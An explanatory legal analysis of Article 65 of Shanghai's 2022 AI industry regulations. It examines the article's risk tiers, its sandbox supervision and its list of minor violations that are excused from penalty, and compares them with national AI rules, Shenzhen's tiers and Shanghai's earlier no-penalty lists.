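# Risk Tiers, Sandbox Supervision and the No-Penalty List in Shanghai's 2022 AI Regulations

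## What Article 65 says and who applies it

The Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector (the Shanghai regulations) are a Chinese local law intended mainly to help the artificial intelligence (AI) industry grow. The Standing Committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted them on 22 September 2022, and they have been in force since 1 October 2022. Article 65 sets out three tools for regulating the industry. Risk tiers impose different duties on AI products and services depending on their risk. Sandbox supervision lets a company try a new product under a regulator's watch, within set limits, before officials apply or write the ordinary rules. A no-penalty list names minor violations that draw no administrative penalty if the offender meets stated conditions.

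The article could apply to everyday products, such as software that ranks job applicants or a shop's customer-service chatbot. How much it requires of the people who make and use them depends on its verbs, some of which are much more binding than others, and on detailed rules that it leaves to the city government.

### Purpose and legal rank

The official English text of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) has 72 articles in six chapters. The first 12 articles are general provisions. The next 14 cover computing power, algorithms, data and research, followed by 19 on building up the industry and 18 on the use of AI in business, daily life and city administration. Articles 64 to 70 cover governance and security, and the last two are supplementary. Much of the text outside the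 governance chapter lists forms of support, including public computing power for small firms, tax deductions for research spending, and household registration for skilled staff.

Yan Rui, the Standing Committee's director of legal affairs, presented the law in the same spirit at a media briefing on the day of its adoption, saying that it "places emphasis on industry innovation and guidance for future development" (Wang, 2022, *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*).

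Shanghai's AI regulation was China's first at the provincial level, as Xinhua's *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) reports. China Justice Observer's *Shanghai Promulgates China's First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022) calls it the first local one, but the southern city of Shenzhen, which does not have Shanghai's provincial rank, had already passed its own on 30 August 2022. Shenzhen's regulations, available in English as CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, took effect on 1 November, a month after Shanghai's.

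That rank determines what the city may legislate on. Under China's Legislation Law, the people's congress of a province-level city, or its standing committee when the full congress is not sitting, may pass local regulations (地方性法规) to suit local conditions. These regulations can fill in the detail of national laws, deal with local affairs, and cover subjects that national authorities have not yet legislated on. Only national law can govern certain subjects, including crimes and their punishment, restrictions on personal liberty, and the basic rules of civil law. Local regulations must not contradict national laws or the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, but they rank above rules that the city government issues.

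Article 1 of the Shanghai regulations reflects this order by stating that the Standing Committee made them "according to the relevant laws and administrative rules". So if a national rule imposes a duty on a chatbot operator, Article 65 cannot remove it. The detailed rules that the city government writes under Article 65 rank lower still.

### The three paragraphs of Article 65

The article has three paragraphs, and their force varies from sentence to sentence.

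| Paragraph | Official English | Chinese term | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "explore tier-based governance and sandbox regulation" | 分级治理 (tiered governance), 沙盒监管 (sandbox supervision) | Officials must explore both |
| 2, high risk | "placed under list management and subject to compliance review" | 清单式管理 (list management), 合规审查 (compliance review) | Mandatory |
| 2, medium and low risk | "pre-disclosure and post-control" | 事前披露 (prior disclosure), 事后控制 (after-the-fact control) | Mandatory |
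| 2, last sentence | "relevant procedures shall be formulated separately" | 具体办法 (implementing measures) | Mandatory for the city government, with no deadline |
| 3 | "may, in accordance with the law, formulate a list" | 不予行政处罚清单 (no-penalty list) | Optional |

The first paragraph of Article 65 requires the city government and its departments to keep up with new AI technologies and business models, and to write, amend or repeal regulatory rules and standards accordingly. They are also to "explore" (探索) tiered governance and a sandbox, so a department that studied a sandbox seriously and decided against it would arguably have complied. The lawmakers used the same verb for other ideas they had not settled, including a filing system for tested algorithm models (Article 16) and a negative list (负面清单) of prohibited or restricted AI activities (Article 9). The negative list is separate from both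 the high-risk list and the no-penalty list of Article 65.

The second paragraph is much firmer. It puts high-risk products and services on an official list and subjects them to a compliance review that follows the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. The Chinese text, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), ends the three principles with 等 ("such as" or "and so on"), so a reviewer working from it could apply further principles. The English version omits the word, which makes the list closed. Neither version of the sentence specifies who draws up the official list, whether a department, an outside assessor or the company itself carries out the review, or whether the review has to come before launch.

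Medium- and low-risk products follow the same rules. Providers release information before the product goes into use (prior disclosure), and officials intervene afterwards if necessary (after-the-fact control). The stated aim is to promote "trial application" (先行先试), a stock phrase in Chinese reform policy for running a pilot before general rules exist. The article does not specify what providers must disclose or to whom.

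The last sentence of the second paragraph leaves the details to the municipal government. The English translation, "relevant procedures", is too narrow. 具体办法 is closer to "specific measures", and 办法 is a common title for substantive Chinese government rules, so the municipal government could use such measures to define the tiers as well as to set procedures. Because of where it appears, the sentence is most naturally read as covering the risk tiers but not the sandbox or the no-penalty list.

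The first two paragraphs of Article 65 are in some tension, because the first has officials explore tiered governance while the second presents the tiers as settled obligations. The second paragraph probably binds the city to a particular design for its tiers, with companies acquiring duties they can actually perform once the implementing measures exist. A company can hardly submit to a review before anyone has drawn up the list or published the criteria. One could still argue that the obligations have bound companies since 1 October 2022, since Article 72 gives the whole text that starting date and makes no exception for Article 65.

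The English translation of the third paragraph also differs from the Chinese. In the English, departments may draw up, "in accordance with the law", a list of minor illegal acts that attract no penalty. In the Chinese, 依法 ("according to law") comes directly before the words for imposing no penalty. On that wording, the list collects cases in which the law already lets officials waive a penalty, and listing an act does not itself create the waiver. The English also says that departments "shall urge" people to comply through criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings, but the Chinese has no separate word for "shall". The only modal verb in the Chinese sentence is 可以 ("may"), which seems to cover these softer measures as well as the list.

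### What the drafters wanted

Shanghai made this law quickly. According to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Artificial intelligence on the agenda of local legislation* (2022), the city's Justice Bureau announced in February 2022 that an AI industry law was on that year's legislation plan. The legislature had published a draft by 2 September, took comments until 13 September, and adopted the law on 22 September.

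The draft released for public consultation already included the sandbox. MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022), a notice from a regulatory news service, lists it together with an AI ethics committee and stronger ethics rules for developers. The notice does not mention risk tiers or a no-penalty list, but it is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of the draft, so the omission is weak evidence that the Standing Committee added either of them later. It remains unsettled whether the wording of Article 65 changed before adoption.

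Companies' requests are better documented. Xinmin Evening News (2022) described a consultation meeting on 8 September at a business park in Yangpu district with nearly 40 AI and big-data firms. Company representatives wanted fast-track review for every patent that serves the AI industry, and a clause supporting private firms that would make it easier for the park to offer subsidies and tax refunds. They also cared about data protection, and the newspaper reported general agreement that development and governance should advance together. It recorded no comment on risk tiers or penalties. The patent request may have slightly loosened the wording of the regulations. The newspaper quoted the draft as covering "AI patent applications", while Article 35 as adopted covers "relevant" applications in the AI field.

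Press accounts of the finished law stressed different parts of it. Yao (2022), in *人工智能发展须守“行为底线”* ("AI development must keep to 'bottom lines of conduct'"), led with security inspections and the acts that the regulations forbid. Wang (2022), writing for English-language readers in *Shanghai heads for AI high ground*, highlighted the no-penalty list and quoted Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer, who defended it by arguing that research proceeds by making mistakes. China Justice Observer likewise described the list as sparing AI scientists penalties for "misdemeanors".

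Both accounts make the list sound narrower than it is. The third paragraph refers to "production and business operations", so a shop with a faulty chatbot could benefit, as could a laboratory. "Misdemeanors" is the wrong word, since the violations are administrative and a local regulation has no power over criminal law.

### Which departments share the work

Article 65 refers only to the municipal government and its "relevant departments". Article 6 divides the work on AI among them and puts the municipal department of economy and informatization in charge of the sector. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025) lists its director as head of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. Another translation of the opening chapter, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the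 Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the department the main "oversight" department (主管部门). But Article 6 gives it the tasks of planning, implementing, coordinating and promoting the industry's development, so the body best placed to lead on the risk tiers is also responsible for helping the industry grow.

The other departments have narrower briefs:

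- Development and reform coordinates major projects and infrastructure.
- Science and technology supports research and promotes the governance of AI technology.
- Cyberspace administration handles network security and supervises online content.
- Market regulation covers standards, testing, certification and product quality.
- Human resources and social security, education, health, finance, national security and several more make policies within their own fields to promote the sector.

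None of these departments' duties includes placing products in risk tiers or reviewing the high-risk ones. Responsibility probably depends on the subject matter. The chatbot would then fall under market regulation, and under cyberspace administration where its answers count as online content. The ranking software fits best under human resources and social security, although Article 6 mentions that department only as one that promotes the industry. Article 66 adds an expert committee on AI ethics, whose duties include assessing the potential risks of AI in key areas such as health and public safety. This resembles sorting products by risk, but neither article connects the committee to the tiers.

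### How much counts as AI

The definition of AI will exclude few products. Article 2 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text covers theories, methods, technologies and application systems that use computers or computer-controlled machines to "simulate, extend and expand human intelligence", perceive the environment, and acquire and use knowledge to get the best results. Article 71 ties this to the technologies in the State Council's national AI development plan, including machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision and biometric identification, and also allows for "other key technologies". Software that learns from past hiring decisions to rank applicants is plainly covered, as is a chatbot that interprets customers' questions. It is less clear whether the definition covers a menu of fixed replies that looks like a chatbot.

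Under Article 3, the regulations apply to AI activities within Shanghai's administrative area, including innovation, business development and use. Coverage depends on where the activity takes place, and the article doesn't mention where a company is registered. A Beijing supplier whose ranking software a Shanghai employer uses should probably assume the regulations are relevant to that use.

### No fines of their own

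The regulations set no fines and have no chapter on legal liability, which Chinese regulatory statutes usually place near the end. The Standing Committee could have included fines, since China's Administrative Penalty Law allows local regulations to create them, but it did not do so even for conduct the regulations prohibit outright. Article 67 forbids, among other things, products that discriminate against users by sex, age or religion, and the use of algorithms for price discrimination or consumer fraud. Article 69 bars employers that use AI in recruitment from setting discriminatory conditions.

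Any penalty has to come from another law. If an employer's ranking software screens out women, the employer is in breach of Article 69, but officials would have to use employment law to punish it. They would use consumer protection law if a company's chatbot deceived customers, and the national Personal Information Protection Law if it misused their data. A company that skipped the compliance review for a high-risk product would face no fine under Article 65. Officials could still inspect its use of AI under Article 64 or call the company in for a talk. Public bodies might also stop buying the product, since Article 46 directs them to purchase AI that is "safe and reliable".

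The absence of fines in the Shanghai regulations also limits what a no-penalty list can do. Such a list waives penalties set by other laws, most of which are national and therefore outrank the regulations. A department can safely list only violations that those laws already allow it to excuse.

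## Placing a product in a risk tier and finding its duties

The second paragraph of Article 65 implies a short procedure. A company first decides whether its product is high-risk. If so, it finds the product on the official list and takes it through a compliance review. If not, it discloses information before launch, and officials may intervene afterwards. Companies can't follow this procedure with much confidence, because every step depends on details that the article leaves to the city government's implementing measures, and there is no sign that the city has published any. Most of the duties a company can identify today come from other articles and from national rules.

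### Deciding whether a product is high-risk

Article 65 does not define high risk. It gives no examples and no criteria, such as how severe the harm could be or how many people it could reach. It is also unclear whether the company or an official decides if a product is high-risk. A company could reasonably argue that only listed products are high-risk for legal purposes, since it has no other way of knowing. But the article can also be read to mean that a product is high-risk because of what it does, and that officials then add it to the list.

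Other articles in the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text suggest what the high-risk list might include. One gives the ethics committee the job of assessing risks to health and public safety. Article 68 requires companies that provide biometric identification to adopt "secure and controllable" safeguards and a system for managing their algorithms, and it requires officials to supervise these companies more closely. Article 69 specifically covers the use of AI in hiring, promotion, work assignments and discipline. None of these articles calls anything high-risk, but whoever drafts the list would probably start with the subjects that already worried the legislature.

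On that basis, the software that ranks job applicants could be classed as high-risk or not. It affects people's livelihoods and can discriminate against thousands of applicants before anyone notices, but it poses no danger to life or public safety. The shop's chatbot is probably not high-risk if it answers questions about deliveries and refunds, but it might be if a pharmacy used it to advise on drug doses. Article 65 refers to "products and services" rather than uses, so it is unclear whether one product could belong to two tiers.

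### The list and the compliance review

The municipal department of economy and informatization is the body most likely to keep the high-risk list, since Article 9 gives it the lead on the negative list. No rules cover how a product gets onto the high-risk list or comes off it, or whether a company can object. For the ranking software, it is also unclear who would have to act, because one firm develops it and many employers use it.

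The regulations give equally little detail on the compliance review and do not explain its three principles. Necessity and legitimacy also appear in China's data protection law, where they mean roughly that a company should have a proper purpose and collect no more data than that purpose needs. A reviewer would probably interpret them similarly here. For the ranking software, a sensible file would include an explanation of why the employer needs automated ranking, a justification for each piece of applicant data, the results of tests for bias against women or older applicants, and evidence that a recruiter can override the ranking. This list is a guess at what a future reviewer would want, but most of it would be useful anyway.

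It is also unclear what happens to a product that fails. Officials might block its sale, order changes, or merely record the result.

### Disclosure and later control

The lack of a defined boundary between medium and low risk makes no practical difference for now, because products in both tiers carry the same duties. A company that has concluded its chatbot is not high-risk does not need to decide which of the other two tiers the chatbot belongs in.

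The shop then has to make its disclosure before launch. The public, the customers and a department would each need different information. A cautious shop would tell customers that they are talking to software, explain which questions it can handle and how to reach a person, and keep a dated copy of the notice. These steps would at least be evidence of good faith if a department later asked.

After-the-fact control presumably means inspections, complaints and orders to fix problems, all under powers that officials already have from Article 64 and other laws.

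### The search for the implementing measures

Web searches in late 2026 found no implementing measures for Article 65 and no high-risk list. These could still exist, since officials can circulate working rules without publishing them. But the city's main AI policy documents since 2022 also contain no risk grading.

- **October 2023.** Five municipal bodies issued 11 measures on large models, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), expressly to implement the Shanghai regulations. They promise a centre for testing models' performance, safety and ethics, and help for companies with national security assessments and algorithm filing.
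- **December 2024.** The city government's 22-point plan, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024), calls for testing standards and a testing platform. It also encourages online businesses to use large models for customer support, so the city is actively promoting products like the shop's chatbot.
- **July 2025.** The commission's 12 measures on wider use of AI, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), are mostly subsidies, including 1 billion yuan in vouchers for computing power, models and training data. Safety governance appears as one kind of platform that can receive up to 20 million yuan.

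A review of 2025 by the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission lists five AI policies from that year, on cloud computing, open source, robotics, manufacturing and wider use of AI. None of their titles suggests risk grading.

Favourable press coverage also suggests that Shanghai has no working system of risk tiers. An article from the state magazine *Outlook Weekly*, available in English as Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026), describes Shanghai's achievements in AI governance at length. It praises the 2022 regulations for leaving new businesses room for trial and error, and covers model filing, compliance advice and even guidelines on electronic evidence. It doesn't mention a working tier system, though its reporters probably would have if the city had one.

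Shanghai's economy and informatization commission issued another AI list under the same regulations, *上海人工智能示范应用清单（2023）* (2023). It covers "demonstration applications", which are uses of AI that the city wants to spread, such as large models in finance and medicine, so a product's appearance on it is unrelated to its risk tier. The city also has rules for a negative list on data exports, but these don't cover AI as such.

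### What Shanghai law offers in the meantime

A company could check its planned activity against the prohibitions and restrictions in Article 9's negative list, but only if departments publish the list.

Article 16 is more useful. It encourages companies to test their algorithm models or have a third party do so. If a model involves the public interest, the article also encourages them to send the evaluation report to the economy and informatization department and explain the model's purpose and basic principles in plain language. These steps are voluntary, and officials need only explore the filing system for tested models. Still, such a report would cover much of what a compliance review or disclosure duty is likely to require. It may also have commercial value, since the 2023 large-model measures support state-owned enterprises and public institutions in giving preference to tested products.

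A company unsure of its product's tier could also ask the ethics committee, which assesses risks and gives advice. Article 66 does not make the committee's opinion binding on any department, so a favourable answer would not settle the tier.

The prohibitions apply in every tier. Article 67 bars the shop from using its chatbot to quote loyal customers higher prices, or letting it leak their personal information. Its ban on discriminatory products is a poor fit for the ranking software because it protects "users", and the software's user is arguably the employer. Article 69 closes most of this gap by covering recruitment directly. But it binds the employer and does not mention the developer, so an employer buying ranking software should ask for bias tests and assign responsibility for them in the contract.

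### National filing rules

National rules impose firmer duties, including some that require providers to file their algorithms or models with the cyberspace authorities. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of China's AI rules for the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), explains that the algorithm rules in force since March 2022 cover services that use ranking, filtering or personalised recommendation to deliver online information to users. The filing duty applies only to services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. A recruitment website that ranks candidates might come under the algorithm rules, but it would rarely need to file. Software that runs inside one employer's personnel department is probably not covered by them.

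The Personal Information Protection Law poses a greater legal risk for the ranking software. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and companies must complete an impact assessment before using personal information to make them. If a decision has a major effect on a person's interests, that person can demand an explanation, and can refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone. An employer that rejects every applicant below a certain score without human involvement is therefore taking a real legal risk, even if Shanghai never publishes a high-risk list. The maximum fine under this law is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover (China Briefing, 2026).

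Which rules apply to the chatbot depends on whether it generates its own answers. If it does, and it serves the public, it comes under the national rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion. A shop that uses a model already filed by its developer can generally complete a simpler local registration. A chatbot that picks from fixed replies should fall outside these rules because it doesn't generate content.

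Filing is the most visible part of Shanghai's AI governance. According to the article that Fudan University republished, the city had 157 registered generative AI services on 3 April 2026, up from 150 on 16 March, and officials had also given one-on-one compliance guidance to more than 100 companies. China Briefing reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for paid help with a single generative AI filing.

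A chatbot with a personality could be subject to further rules. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released draft rules, finalised in 2026, for AI services that imitate human character and engage users in "emotional interaction". *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026) treats that phrase as central to the draft's definition and suggests that it may need clarifying. As drafted, the definition would not cover an ordinary refund assistant but might cover a virtual shop assistant designed to befriend customers.

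### National ethics review

China's national trial measures on AI ethics review now contain the closest equivalent to Article 65's high-risk procedure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued them on 3 April 2026, with immediate effect. Like Article 65, the measures combine an official list with a review, but they also specify who reviews, by what criteria and how fast. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives a full translation.

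The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order or health. The organisation doing the work must set up an ethics committee, or use an outside service centre if it has no committee able to do the review. The project leader submits the technical plan, data sources, intended uses and a risk assessment. At least five committee members then consider the project's social value, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy protection. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it, with extensions for complex cases, and it normally reviews approved projects at least once a year. Two members can review a project under a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life.

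Projects on a national list need a further review by government-appointed experts, and follow-up at least every six months. The list has three entries:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks

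A project can skip the expert stage if it already faces filing or approval rules that include ethical requirements.

The developer of the ranking software should expect an ordinary committee review, focused mostly on training data and discrimination. Ranking applicants does not obviously involve a safety or health risk, which the list for the expert stage requires. That list is narrower than Geopolitechs' summary of it, "highly automated decision-making", which might seem to include hiring. The chatbot's developer might qualify for the simplified procedure. A shop that only installs a finished chatbot is probably not conducting research or development.

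Shanghai could also use these measures to add detail to its own risk tiers, since they allow local authorities to write detailed rules. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot of the review system in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Shanghai appears to qualify because its Pudong district has such a zone.

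### A draft national grading standard

Companies may soon have a national method for grading risk as well. On 15 July 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee released a draft standard for AI applications. According to China Briefing, a company first classifies an application by its setting, its task and the system's capabilities. It then grades the application on how likely harm is and how serious it would be, using five levels from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The strictest applicable grade determines the overall level, so a serious risk of discrimination could raise the ranking software's level even if its cybersecurity were excellent.

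Standards of this type are usually recommended rather than compulsory, and the draft's five levels do not match Shanghai's three. A company could still use the draft to document why it considers its chatbot low-risk. No Shanghai department would have to accept the result, but it would be a better argument than the company's opinion alone.

### How Shenzhen words its tiers

The *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, 2022) set tiers that at first look similar to Shanghai's, and they also leave the details to the city government.

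| | Shanghai, Article 65 | Shenzhen, Article 66 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials sort | Products and services | Applications |
| Factors | None given | Risk level, application scenario, scope of influence |
| High risk | Official list and compliance review | Assessment in advance and risk warning |
| Medium and low risk | Prior disclosure and after-the-fact control | Prior disclosure and later tracking |
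| Details | Left to the city government | Left to the city government |

Shenzhen's factors are broad, but a company can use them to reason about its product's risk tier. Ranking software used by one small employer has a narrower scope of influence than the same software on a national recruitment site, so Shenzhen officials could treat the two differently. Shanghai's list would be easier to use if it existed, because a company could look up its product.

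Shenzhen also separates low from medium risk in one respect. Article 44 allows trials of low-risk products that meet advanced international standards but have no Chinese standard yet, except where they involve national security, the public interest or personal safety. Some of Shenzhen's duties don't depend on the tiers. Article 72 requires organisations to assess the possible harm of their AI to public security, commercial order and personal rights, and Article 71 requires a plain explanation of algorithms used in public decisions or in business that affects the public interest. Shanghai only encourages that kind of explanation.

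### Whether the tiers should have been clearer

The obvious criticism of Article 65 is that its undefined tiers give companies no certainty. A firm planning to sell ranking software in Shanghai cannot tell whether it will face a review, how long the review would take, or whether failing would keep the product off the market. Officials could also classify a product as high-risk only after a scandal. This uncertainty can be expensive. In its discussion of the national draft standard, China Briefing says that companies that understand the grading early can design a product for a particular tier, while changing a live product later costs far more.

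Leaving a list of high-risk products out of the text is defensible, because this is a law to promote an industry and AI changes faster than a legislature can amend its statutes. The first paragraph of Article 65 directs officials to keep revising their rules for that reason. The regulations took effect two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a list fixed in September 2022 would have become outdated.

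This is a good argument for leaving the list to the city government, but a much weaker one for having no published list four years later, since rules that can change quickly are only useful once somebody has written them. The national ethics measures show that writing such a list is manageable. Their list has three entries, and the ministries can change it as needed.

Companies may not mind the delay much. Article 65 carries no fines, and a published list would probably bring them new work. The people a compliance review would protect have more to lose. They include job applicants who lost out because of a biased ranking and may never learn that software was involved.

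## Testing in a sandbox and being excused a minor violation

A company unsure which rules will apply to its product might prefer to test it first under a regulator's supervision. Article 65 says only that the city should explore such sandbox testing. The article's third paragraph offers relief to companies that have already committed minor violations. Shanghai has excused minor violations for years, mostly in areas unrelated to AI, but sandbox testing has produced very little so far.

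### How a regulatory sandbox works

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes regulatory sandboxes as frameworks that let organisations experiment with new technology in a controlled environment, usually under official oversight and with lighter enforcement. A typical one has four steps:

1. **Entry.** The company applies, explaining what it wants to test and how it will protect users, and the regulator decides whether to admit it.
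2. **Limits.** The regulator caps the length of the trial and the number of users, and specifies which rules it will relax.
3. **Monitoring.** The company reports results and incidents, and the regulator can stop the trial.
4. **Exit.** The company moves to the ordinary rules, changes the product or withdraws it. The regulator decides whether the rules themselves need to change.

For the shop's chatbot, this might mean answering refund questions from 500 customers for three months while staff read every conversation.

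Article 65 leaves out all four steps. It comes closest when it tells officials to keep revising their rules, since they could use what they learned from a trial to do so. The most serious gap for a company is legal protection, because the article doesn't guarantee that a firm that lets officials watch its experiment won't be punished for what they see.

The city could promise only limited leniency because national law outranks its rules. Officials could use whatever discretion the law gives them over penalties, but a chatbot that needs national filing would still need it when tested in a Shanghai sandbox.

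### The search for an AI sandbox in Shanghai

Web searches in late 2026 found no AI trial that Shanghai had run as a sandbox under Article 65. Officials may have run one quietly, but such a trial is also missing from documents where it would likely appear. The city government's December 2024 plan, written partly to implement the Shanghai regulations, includes a testing platform and pilot projects using at least 100 robots, but it doesn't mention sandbox supervision.

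Nor does 千龙网's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), an admiring account of the city's AI governance from July of that year. It mentions the risk tiers and a compliance guidance centre at Mosu Space (模速空间), a Shanghai base for large-model companies. The centre helps firms with matters such as data security and algorithm filing. This is useful to a company with a new chatbot, but it is advice on following the existing rules.

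At the national level, experts are still recommending an AI sandbox. Yicai's *中国加紧筹建世界人工智能合作组织* (June 2026) quoted an article by Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Yu called for China to tolerate some errors by AI technologies at an early stage and to "explore" sandbox supervision, the same verb that Article 65 had used almost four years earlier.

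Shanghai's closest equivalent to an AI sandbox is a plan for banks and insurers. 央广网's *上海金融监管局出台16条新政* (2026) reports that the city's financial regulator issued 16 measures on AI in September 2026. One would let financial institutions gradually use large models to serve customers directly, for example to answer product questions or guide people through a transaction. Institutions had held back partly because it was unclear how to comply and who would be liable.

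| Step | Article 65 | Planned finance pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No rule | Open to financial institutions, if Shanghai joins a national pilot scheme |
| Limits | No rule | A "controllable environment", with no reported caps on users or time |
| Monitoring | No rule | Linked to the cyberspace authorities' filing and registration systems, with no reported duty to submit results |
| Exit | No rule | Wider use once the approach is mature |

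No trial had started when the plan was announced, and Shanghai still had to win a place in the national scheme. The pilot would not strictly be an Article 65 sandbox, because the regulator is the local office of a national body and Article 65 addresses the city government and its departments. The shop's chatbot could not take part, though a bank's could. Still, the plan suggests that participants in a Shanghai sandbox would get room to experiment but would have to deal with the national filing system.

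### Trials under other rules

Shanghai has many other AI trials that could be mistaken for Article 65 sandboxes. Of these, road tests of connected vehicles have the clearest procedure. Article 43 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text supports testing on highways, on city streets and in designated areas, and requires the economy and informatization, transport and public security departments to write the detailed provisions.

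National trial rules issued in 2021 show how such a test proceeds. A company first tests its vehicle on a closed course and takes out accident insurance of at least 5 million yuan per vehicle. It then drives on approved roads with a safety driver, while the vehicle records data that investigators can use after a crash. Before carrying passengers or goods on a trial basis, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing on the roads concerned, without a traffic offence or an accident in which its vehicle was at fault. Officials can end the test after a serious crash. An applicant can look up all four steps of a sandbox in these rules, but they don't help a company that makes office software.

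Article 50 calls for Pudong, a large district in eastern Shanghai, to run trials of new institutions for AI in areas including the commercial operation of connected vehicles, AI medical devices, AI-assisted drug development, drones and unmanned ships. These trials can go further than an ordinary municipal sandbox because in 2021 the national legislature authorised Shanghai's legislature to pass special regulations for Pudong that depart from national law in some respects. The city used this power to regulate vehicles with no driver on board, in rules that took effect in February 2023.

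Financial technology also has a separate scheme. Since 2020, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, has supervised trials in Shanghai of new financial products, some of which use AI. The scheme predates the Shanghai regulations and takes its authority from the central bank, though commentators often call it China's regulatory sandbox.

Chinese officials also talk about opening up "scenarios" (场景), as in Article 48, which has the city build test environments in real settings. Stokols (2026), in *China's Scenario-based Innovation*, defines a scenario as a bounded, real-world environment where a technology can be deployed, observed and improved before it is commercially viable. For example, a hospital offers a scenario when it lets a company test a robot on one ward. The scenario becomes a regulatory sandbox only if a regulator sets the terms and is willing to adjust how the rules apply.

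"Sandbox" has an unrelated meaning in software, where it isolates a program so that it can't damage anything outside. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeClaw, a platform for AI agents, works this way. In an interview with 新民周刊 (2026), one of the laboratory's scientists compared it to a water tank that the agents can't get out of. Companies can use such a tool without official permission, but it gives them no legal protection.

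### Two ways to go unpunished

The no-penalty list has a firmer legal basis than the sandbox, because national law already tells officials when to excuse a violation. The first paragraph of Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law contains two tests:

- If a violation is minor, the offender corrects it promptly and it has caused no harm, officials do not impose a penalty.
- If it is a first violation, the harm is slight and the offender corrects it promptly, officials may decide not to impose one.

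To be excused, an offender must meet all the conditions of the legal test. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市民政领域轻微违法行为依法不予行政处罚清单* (2023) explains how the bureau's officials apply them. They can treat a violation as minor if, for instance, it was brief, earned no money and affected few people. Correction counts as prompt even if the offender stops only when ordered to.

The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation uses more exact figures in its *上海市市场监管领域不予行政处罚和减轻行政处罚实施办法* (2024). A violation is normally brief if it lasted less than two months. Illegal gains count as small if they are below 1,000 yuan, and the value of the goods involved counts as small if it is below 5,000 yuan. A violation is the offender's first if officials find no decision against the offender for the same kind of violation in the previous five years. Earlier decisions to excuse the offender count, so a company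 can't keep claiming to be a first-time offender. The measures are also more generous to first-time offenders than national law requires. Officials "may" waive the penalty under Article 33, but under the measures they should do so in principle.

The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Provisions of Shanghai Municipality on the Implementation of Non-imposition and Mitigation* (2026), an official translation of the city's rules for urban management officers, distinguishes "non-imposition" of a penalty from "mitigation", which generally means a penalty below the legal minimum. If the law sets a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, mitigation might reduce it to 5,000, while non-imposition means no fine. Instead, officials criticise the offender, call the people responsible in for a talk, or send a letter explaining which rule was broken and how to comply. The offender still has to fix the problem,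 and anyone harmed can still claim compensation.

### From 34 violations to a regional system

Shanghai began listing excusable violations more than three years before it passed the AI regulations. Its first list, reproduced in Zhong Lun's *中英文版《市场轻微违法违规经营行为免罚清单》* (2019), took effect in March 2019 and covered 34 violations, 28 in market regulation and six in fire safety. Most were small lapses, such as leaving the patent number out of an advertisement or blocking a fire hydrant that could be cleared on the spot. The city relied on an earlier version of the first test for 26 of the violations and on rules for particular fields for the other eight.

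Officials had excused more than 600 violations by November 2019, according to *Exemptions from fines improve business environment in Shanghai* (Zhou, 2019). One trading company in Minhang district faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan for advertising its products online with the phrase "the latest patent", which broke advertising law. Officials excused the company after it showed that it had applied for a patent and had not meant to mislead anyone, and then changed the wording. Its founder worried less about the fine than about the credit blacklisting that would have followed a penalty and held back the business.

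The lists were meant to change the behaviour of companies and also of officials, by giving them something to cite when they excused a violation. The law already allowed leniency, but its wording was so general that front-line officers didn't know how to apply it or didn't dare to, as 上海市司法局's *上海市再推出 4 份企业轻微违法免罚清单* (2021) explains. By the end of November 2021, Shanghai had lists in eight fields and had excused about 4,230 cases. A revision of the national Administrative Penalty Law that year expanded the grounds for leniency, and Shanghai started adding first violations to its lists.

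The justice bureau put the waived fines at over 510 million yuan, based on the lowest fine the law allowed in each case. That averages about 120,000 yuan per case, which is a lot for a minor violation, probably partly because some Chinese laws set high minimum fines. Under the Advertising Law, for example, a business that calls its product "the best" faces a fine of at least 200,000 yuan, so for a small shop a waiver may be the only proportionate outcome.

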